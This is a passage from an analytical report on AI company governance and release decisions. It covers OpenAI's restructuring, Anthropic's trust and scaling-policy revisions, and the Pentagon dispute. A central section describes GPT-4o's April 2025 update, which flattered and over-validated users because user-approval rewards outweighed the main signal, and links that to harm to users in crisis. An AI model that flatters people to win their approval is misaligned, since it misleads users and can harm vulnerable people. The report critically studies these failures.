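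The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, in a new public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft held about 27%, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft-OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. Only the foundation can appoint the corporation's directors. It can also remove them, as can shareholders by a two-thirds vote, but the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the foundation opposed a removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares, so they could not succeed without Microsoft. That protection will shrink if OpenAI issues more shares.

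The two states also obtained commitments on safety. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security matters. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the corporation's board but may attend its meetings and receives all the information its directors regularly get. This partly addresses McCauley's complaint that directors depended on what the chief executive told them.

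OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or a weakening of its own rights. OpenAI's senior managers must also be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter. The Delaware attorney general has a broad role because state law makes that office the representative of a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

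The power to stop a release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive. Delaying a model costs money, but it leaves the chief executive in office and gives employees less reason to leave at once. The committee can also start with a small demand, such as a further test, whereas the old board's main power was dismissal, which threatened the whole company.

It is less certain whether the committee will use this power. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI promised to add, within a year, a second foundation director who would not sit on the corporation's board. Not For Private Gain doubts that part-time directors can check a company with thousands of employees unless the committee has its own staff. A 2024 document that sets out some of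 the committee's powers was also not public. California's agreement requires annual public reports on the mission but does not require the committee to publish its decisions, so outsiders may never learn whether it stopped a release or chose not to.

The foundation also has more money at stake than before. If the corporation's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, the foundation receives additional shares. Not For Private Gain warns that this could favour speed over caution. The foundation's existing stake creates a similar problem. Microsoft's lawyer valued it at $200 billion during the 2026 trial, so a decision that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the foundation $2 billion. The mission-only rule is supposed to exclude such considerations, but the foundation spends its wealth on curing diseases, so its directors could persuade themselves that the money serves the mission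 too.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, and its failure supports Weissman's doubts more strongly than if it had never tried.

### What the trial settled

Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the charity's purpose, and Microsoft of helping them. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk had himself wanted a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. Musk owned a competing AI company, so both sides had commercial interests in the outcome.

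On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The late filing meant the jury never decided whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable duties (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), so the verdict is not an endorsement of OpenAI's governance.

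David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert, testified at the trial that a non-profit board could not tolerate a chief executive who skipped a required safety review and misled others about it, even if the model later proved safe. The normalisation of deviance erodes this standard. But Schizer was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers had alleged, and Sutskever's uncertainty about GPT-4 Turbo shows that this part of their case was weak.

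### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic designed its own safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before OpenAI's crisis. The trust is a group of outsiders who gradually gained the power to elect most of the company's directors. Lawyers who helped draft the arrangement described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details.

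According to Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026, the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. On almost everything else, seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, control 50.1% of the vote through a single special share held by a company. They can give away their ordinary shares, as they have pledged to do with 80% of their equity, without losing this vote. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

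Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If he is right about the voting rules, a dispute between the trust and Amodei could resemble OpenAI's in 2023, except that employees who backed their chief executive would have formal votes as well as the option of leaving.

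| Source of pressure | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since its 2026 listing |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders who want faster releases | Directors must put the mission first on safety, but a two-thirds vote can remove some of them | Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or elect most directors |
| Managers who want to release a risky model | A foundation committee can stop the release | The trust can act through the directors it elects |
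| Staff who threaten to leave | No direct protection | No direct protection, and staff can help the founders overrule the trust |
| Suppliers of money and computing power | No direct protection | Suppliers can't outvote the founders but can still refuse new deals |

Anthropic's design gives its founders more protection from shareholders than OpenAI gives its directors. That helps if the founders want to delay a profitable model and investors object. It helps less if the founders are wrong, because the trust might then need to restrain the people the design best protects. OpenAI's committee has a more specific power over releases, but its members are closer to the board they supervise.

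Neither design removes the need for computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. When Anthropic went public in November, Google bought about $10 billion of its shares and the chip company Broadcom about $1 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom also supplies Anthropic's equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. Both companies can influence Anthropic without votes because it will want more computers from them.

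The founders also remain under competitive pressure. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI, and makes a slower pace depend on the rest of the industry. A founder who can't be outvoted may still believe that slowing down alone would be fatal to the company, a problem Anthropic has already had to address in its safety framework. The trust has not yet tried to remove a chief executive against the wishes of the founders and staff.

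## The GPT-4o release and the update of April 2025

AI developers decide every few weeks or months whether a model is ready for the public. OpenAI made two such decisions about GPT-4o, a model for text, images and sound that powered ChatGPT. It launched the model in May 2024, six months after Altman returned as chief executive. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter people, then withdrew the update within days.

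### One week of safety tests

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, which rates a model's dangerous capabilities from low to critical. OpenAI may release a model only if it is rated medium or below with safeguards in place, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024).

A July 2024 Washington Post report, carried by the Sun Journal, found that testers had squeezed the GPT-4o evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Three people told the newspaper that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

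A member of OpenAI's preparedness team replied that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing was not ideal. The team had rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests revealed anything alarming. The team member remembered the conclusion as "Let's not do it again." A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners and would allow more time for testing in future.

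The two sides agree on most of the facts. The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company could have responded to a bad result by launching a weaker model on the same date. But the plan could work only if someone recognised a problem in time. The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risk ratings and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse the results.

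Employees expected GPT-4o to pass its tests, so their complaint was mainly about how OpenAI was treating its own rules. A company that sets the launch date and plans the launch party before testing is finished makes it awkward for anyone to report a bad result. Outsiders could not judge the tests at the time because OpenAI did not publish the system card until 8 August, nearly three months after the launch.

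The following spring the Financial Times reported that such short tests had become common. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that OpenAI had once given testers months but now gave them days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. One current tester called this "reckless".

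If both newspapers are right, OpenAI kept its promise of more time for less than a year. But the number of days is a crude measure of care, because a team that has rehearsed and automated its tests can do more in a week than an unprepared one, and a small change to a familiar model needs less work than a new model. None of OpenAI's release tests measured the fault it released two weeks after the Financial Times report, so more time for the same tests would not have caught it.

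### How the model came to flatter users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. Staff first train it on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

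The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval makes up a share w of the total, the frank answer scores 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w and the flattering one scores 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one-third. Suppose w starts at 20% and two separate changes each add 10 percentage points. Engineers who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong, because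 the frank answer would still score higher, but both changes together raise w to 40%, and training starts to reward flattery.

### The evidence before the launch

Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about what happened next. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The engineers then gave these to some users in A/B tests, which compare versions by showing them to different groups. The most successful was known internally as HH.

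| Source of evidence | What it indicated about HH | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat | Generally good results | Favoured release |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users | One of the best candidates | Could have blocked release, but did not |
| A/B tests with a small share of users | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily | Decided the matter |
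| Expert testers | Something felt slightly off | OpenAI's leaders set it aside |
| A release test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none | None |

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back HH, an update with good test results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the trial users had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

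The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI's public account understates what its experts had noticed.

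The people who approved HH knew about the testers' doubts, so structural secrecy does not explain this decision. It more closely resembles the argument over Challenger's seals, when Boisjoly had a worry he could not quantify. OpenAI had numbers in favor of release and only a feeling against it. But the numbers were much weaker evidence than they looked. People tend to like flattery, so users would have preferred HH whether it was more helpful or merely more flattering. The trial could not distinguish between these possibilities, and neither could a larger one.

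A small trial is also bad at detecting rare harm. After releasing a later model in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people. If an update raised the rate by half, the trial would contain 10 or 11 such people, but even without an increase, chance would produce 11 or more about one time in ten. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, the same increase would add about 175,000 people. In any case, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

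### A quick withdrawal and a slower repair

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

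That previous version, GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had caused the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when GPT-5 replaced it. Experts agree that GPT-5 is safer for people in distress, but a Stanford psychiatrist who helped test it found that it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

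OpenAI first explained the failure on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It attributed the failure to giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, found that explanation "relatively thin" but compared OpenAI's longer one of 2 May to a good engineering report on a service failure.

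In the second account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. Previously it had used its measures of deception and hallucination (made-up facts) more to track progress than to stop releases. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch and to publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

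OpenAI's most important promise was to block a launch based on testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. That rule could have stopped HH in April. But OpenAI did not say how strong an objection must be or who decides, so managers can still reopen the argument at each launch, as Kroll and colleagues warn. Outsiders also can't tell how often testers object and are overruled.

### Growth targets and rivals

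Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that tracking how often people used it was "controversial" when OpenAI began doing so in early 2023. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI argues that people return to a product they find useful. That is often true, but a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This gave the company reason for caution, although the study does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may use chatbots more.

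The clearest evidence of competition comes from October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with the safer GPT-5, which some users found cold. Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend, and said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems.

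This is strong evidence that rivalry affected OpenAI's priorities in October, but no published document shows that OpenAI released HH in April because it feared a rival. Investors' expectations could have led OpenAI to pay the same attention to daily use even without competitors. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022 while competing in the same industry, so competition alone can't explain why OpenAI's release process lacked one. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems and had told its models to avoid sycophancy, but it had not made a test for sycophancy part of the decision to launch.

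### Lawsuits and what courts have decided

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. This count can't show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI did not release HH until late April, so it can't account for the earlier conversations, and the case concerns GPT-4o more generally.

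The family's lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI rushed out a dangerous product "to try to win the AI race". The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents other plaintiffs, alleges that OpenAI bypassed meaningful safety tests on GPT-4o. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

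OpenAI's own statements support part of the plaintiffs' account. The company has acknowledged that its schedule was tight in 2024, that it released HH despite its testers' doubts, and that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The statements do not establish that it skipped essential tests, that it knowingly chose growth over users' safety, or that a longer test would have prevented a death.

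Courts have so far dealt mostly with procedure. In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. The judge reasoned that the state cases might not settle every claim, and did not find OpenAI at fault.

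The coordinated group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) identifies a central dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general also sued in October, alleging that OpenAI claimed its products were safe while releasing models without enough testing.

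### Learning by release

OpenAI argues that its tests can't anticipate everything, and that real use helps it notice subtle problems such as a change in tone. For example, offline tests and a user trial missed the fault in HH, the April 2025 update, but the public found it within two days, and OpenAI began to reverse the update on the fourth day. Another month of the same tests would have delayed the improvements and probably found nothing. Real conversations also helped OpenAI estimate how many users were in distress, which it could not have learned from offline tests.

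This argument works for faults that many people notice, dislike and report, and that the developer can undo by restoring an earlier model. It fails for milder faults such as GG's flattery, which drew much less protest. Some of the people GG harmed most were delighted with it, and a person who believes that a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe doesn't press the thumbs-down button. Altman and other leaders received strange emails from such users in March, but the company took months to understand the scale of the problem.

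The danger was also foreseeable. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

A developer can also learn from real use without exposing everyone at once. OpenAI's plan for volunteer testers is one way to do this, if someone asks them about more than whether they liked the answers and follows them long enough to see slow effects. But restoring an old model can't reverse a death, and a small group of volunteers may include nobody who is vulnerable. Learning by release works even less well for the risk of biological weapons. The victims would not be the users, an attacker would not report that the safeguards had failed,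 and the attack might be the first clear sign of the failure.

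## Anthropic's pause promise and its dispute with the Pentagon

OpenAI did not specify how strong a tester's objection must be to block a launch. Anthropic had tried to settle such questions in advance. In 2023 it published conditions under which it would stop training or releasing models, whatever its rivals did. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. Two days later it refused to let the US military use its Claude models without restriction, and it kept refusing after the government tried to cut it off from federal work. Anthropic set both limits unilaterally, and comparing the one it dropped with the one it kept helps show which kinds of unilateral commitment can survive competition.

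### The promise of September 2023

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous microbes. Each level paired a set of capabilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but not reliably enough to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

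Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make the model's weights hard for criminals to steal. Before releasing it, the company had to have experts try to extract dangerous help from it and confirm that they could not. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to follow these rules.

A model could cross a threshold between two tests, so Anthropic built in a margin. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also aimed to design tests that would give a warning at about a sixth of the level that worried it. If danger began at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning at 100. A model that triggered no warning at 99 could grow to 396 before its next test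 and still be below 600. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. If a model had already crossed the threshold, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it called the most immediate requirements "difficult, binding constraints". It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception did not cover ordinary competition. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

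### Revisions before 2026

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it widened the exception. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, a footnote now allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

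The 2024 version also extended the time between full assessments from three months to six. It dropped the sixfold margin because Anthropic no longer thought it could predict how large the margin should be. In March 2025 the company stopped promising to define the tests for the next level by the time it reached the current one. In May 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against attacks by sophisticated insiders, and the same month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model.

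Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change. For example, it argued that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk of biological misuse. It also made one rule stricter in 2024, when it committed to treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that it had not. Still, relaxing a standard in the month when it first applies is a possible sign of the normalisation of deviance.

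| Version | If safeguards fall behind | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Only in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Anthropic pauses training or withdraws the model | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause | It promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
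| July 2026 | It "would strongly consider pausing" | As in February 2026 |

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said the old policy's promise had pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and that the ASL-3 safeguards had proved affordable. It added that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such documents.

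Anthropic had also hoped its thresholds would help persuade the world that a danger had arrived, but its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Developers also have stronger models by the time such a trial ends than the one it tested.

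Governments had also moved slowly, and US policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for higher levels looked too hard for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described its top standard for protecting model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

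Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stated that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Its central argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

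Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Competition strengthens that incentive but does not create it, because a company without rivals would also lose money by stopping and would find ambiguous tests just as hard to interpret.

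The argument about rivals depends on Anthropic being safer than they are. Suppose three developers are equally likely to build the first extremely dangerous model, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic builds it and 20% if either of the others does. The overall chance is about 16.7%, and it rises to 20% if Anthropic drops out. But pausing would be safer if it alarmed governments or the other developers enough to bring the risk from the others below 16.7%. In Gan's model, where all three companies are alike, restraint by one of them reduces the danger. Every developer can also believe it is the careful one, and if they all do, none will pause.

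### What replaced it

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The plans and recommendations differ widely for models that could help create new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal such a model, which would probably require security against some state-backed thieves. Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses and to share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers.

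Anthropic now lists its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One was to build an internal system that could find as many ways around its biological and chemical filters as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them through its bug bounty programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. This suggests that the goals do lead to work being completed, but Anthropic chose the goal, the comparison and the deadline, and assessed the result itself.

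Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff can use, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the reports. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. This extra approval is a useful check because a company racing its rivals can easily use that argument as an excuse.

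Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company must not stop them from publishing criticism. Since April 2026 the trust has had the power to demand a review and to approve the reviewers, which partly avoids the problem with New York's vehicle tests.

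An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the pause promise. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a competitor finds a much better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

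Both promises to delay, and the compulsory outside review, therefore depend on the definition of "highly capable", which is the threshold for AI-driven research that Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed. The change record in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists revisions to this threshold in April and July. Since the July revision, a model does not cross the threshold if AI merely prevents progress from slowing. Anthropic made this change because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. But a company whose AI tools did half of its research work could stay below such a threshold indefinitely.

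Anthropic changed its biology threshold on 26 May, shortly before it released Mythos 5 and judged that the model did not meet the threshold. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The May version is harder to meet in that a model must be able to replace scarce experts, but easier in that the weapons need only be as harmful as COVID-19. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help of this kind, so the new wording may have affected whether the model met the threshold.

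The April revision also added that Anthropic might pause in cases the appendix does not cover. It did so in November, pausing the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic says version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December.

### Whether the promise was ever binding

Critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic and its staff had described the old one. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the policy in an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. People who wanted to halt AI development heard that this was a more practical way to do it. Some may have supported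 or joined Anthropic partly for that reason.

Defenders reply that the policy always had an escape clause and that Anthropic said from the start that it would revise the document. The escape clause argument holds for the October 2024 version but not for the first, which made an exception only for an extreme emergency and ruled out, in a footnote, citing other companies' models as a justification. Readers in 2023 were therefore right to think that the promise held regardless of what competitors did.

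The reply about revision is stronger, because the board could change the policy after consulting the trust, and no outsider could sue Anthropic for doing so. Calling such constraints "binding" was an exaggeration, since they bound the company's staff but not the board.

Williams and Freund, whose views are their own rather than GovAI's, first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. They had never thought a pause likely. They argue that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They think admitting that it would not pause was better than either option. They also stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections, and that no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in as structured a way.

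They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would cause an outcry, but publishing a report that admits high risk and releasing the model anyway probably wouldn't. They worry that other developers will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own rules, without adding its new reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as keeping a minimum number of safety staff or getting the board's consent before releasing models above a certain capability. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

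The case for honesty is persuasive as far as it goes, but it rests on the assumption that the promise was valuable only if Anthropic kept it. A public promise also gives employees something to appeal to before a decision. Thiokol's engineers might have fared better in 1986 if the company had already published a minimum launch temperature, even one that managers could change.

### Could a conditional promise slow a race?

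In theory, a promise that lapses when rivals race can restrain them better than an unconditional one. In the two-company game described earlier, a company whose rival will be careful no matter what expects 72 from going fast and 47.5 from being careful, so it goes fast. If the rival instead promises to be careful only as long as the other company is, going fast leads to a race, which is worth 40, so the company does better by being careful.

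For this to work, the other company has to know about the promise, believe it, and expect a quick response if it speeds up. Anthropic's 2024 clause was badly suited to this because it was in a footnote and Anthropic alone would judge whether a rival's safeguards were equivalent. Also, if Anthropic carried out its threat to weaken its safeguards, the public would bear most of the added risk and OpenAI would lose little. Other developers copied the framework, but there is no public evidence that the promise slowed any of them down.

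OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have clauses about competitors' safeguards. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, writing that its mitigations would protect society only if others adopted similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on whether they did.

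OpenAI's conditions are more demanding, since a company that announces it is lowering its standards invites criticism. But they let the least careful developer determine how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards rated 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective than its rival. The remaining constraint is the requirement not to add meaningfully to the overall risk, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it meets that requirement.

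Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and lower them if rivals were lax, but under version 3.0 of its policy it starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals are strict or far behind. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Suppose Anthropic is 90% sure that each of three competitors has strong safeguards, and these probabilities are independent. It can then be only 73% sure that all three do, which falls short of the "strong evidence" its promise requires. Under the old rule, the same uncertainty would have left Anthropic's strong safeguards in place.

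Clear evidence of a lead would be just as rare. Claude Fable 5.2 kept its lead for only about a week.

### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept contract bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

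Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the appeals court's opinion. The meeting can't have prompted the new safety policy, because Anthropic had set at least one of the roadmap's goals by 19 February.

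Both sides said they opposed the uses in question. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides disagreed over who decides, with Anthropic wanting a limit in the contract and the Pentagon wanting the law to be the only limit.

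On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. He made a formal determination on 3 March, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented.

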